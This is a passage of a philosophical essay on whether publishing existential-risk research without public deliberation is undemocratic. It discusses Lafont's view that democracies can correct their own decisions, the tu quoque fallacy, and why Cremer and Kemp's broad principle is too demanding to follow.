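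On this account, the regress is less worrying because nobody has to prove that the first procedure was perfect if people can correct it later. Citizens who find that their assembly ignores rural areas can change how they select it, whereas people under a permanent council of experts can complain, but only the council can change the rules.

This answer has two limits. Lafont says that her book is a message to fellow democrats and doesn't try to defend democracy against sceptics, so it won't persuade a reader who doubts that everyone subject to the law should have an equal part in making it. Democracies also need time to correct their mistakes. If a democracy votes to allow an experiment and the experiment kills everyone, nobody will be left to reverse the decision. The same is true of a mistake by experts, so this is no reason to let them decide instead, but being able to correct mistakes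 helps least in the cases that existential risk scholars worry about most.

Democratic legislatures already fund universities, protect academic freedom and let rich people set up foundations. If democratic decisions stand until citizens revise them, a philosopher who publishes a strange theory about the far future is acting within rules that a democracy chose. Cremer and Kemp can fairly reply that these democracies are badly flawed and that money influenced the rules, especially those on foundations. But that is an argument for specific reforms of charity law or research funding, and it gives them little reason to call the philosopher undemocratic.

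### Whether an inconsistent critic can be right

If Cremer and Kemp failed to meet their own standard, the standard could still be right, and the researchers they criticise could still fall short of it. Similarly, a doctor who smokes can be right that smoking causes cancer. Defenders of the field would commit the *tu quoque* (Latin for "you too") fallacy if their only answer to the charge of being undemocratic were that the critics hadn't held an assembly either.

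Inconsistency can still be a useful warning. A rule can be hard to follow and still be sound, but if nobody could follow it, including people who sincerely believe in it, there would probably be something wrong with the rule. Cremer and Kemp believed in inclusive deliberation, worked through 28 drafts and looked for people who would disagree with them, but they came nowhere near consulting the public. Two researchers without a large budget could hardly have done so. Deliberative assemblies take months to organise and can cost millions of pounds, so requiring one before publishing a recommendation would stop almost everyone from publishing except the rich donors whose influence worries the critics.

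That is a good reason to reject the broad principle in the first step of the objection. Without it, neither Cremer and Kemp nor Bostrom and Ord did anything undemocratic by publishing their papers. The objection doesn't undermine the narrower principle that a powerful minority shouldn't decide matters for everyone on the basis of values that others had no fair chance to challenge. Cremer and Kemp didn't violate that principle in 2021, because they decided nothing for everyone. Whether the field they criticised violates it depends on how much its donors and advisers decide.
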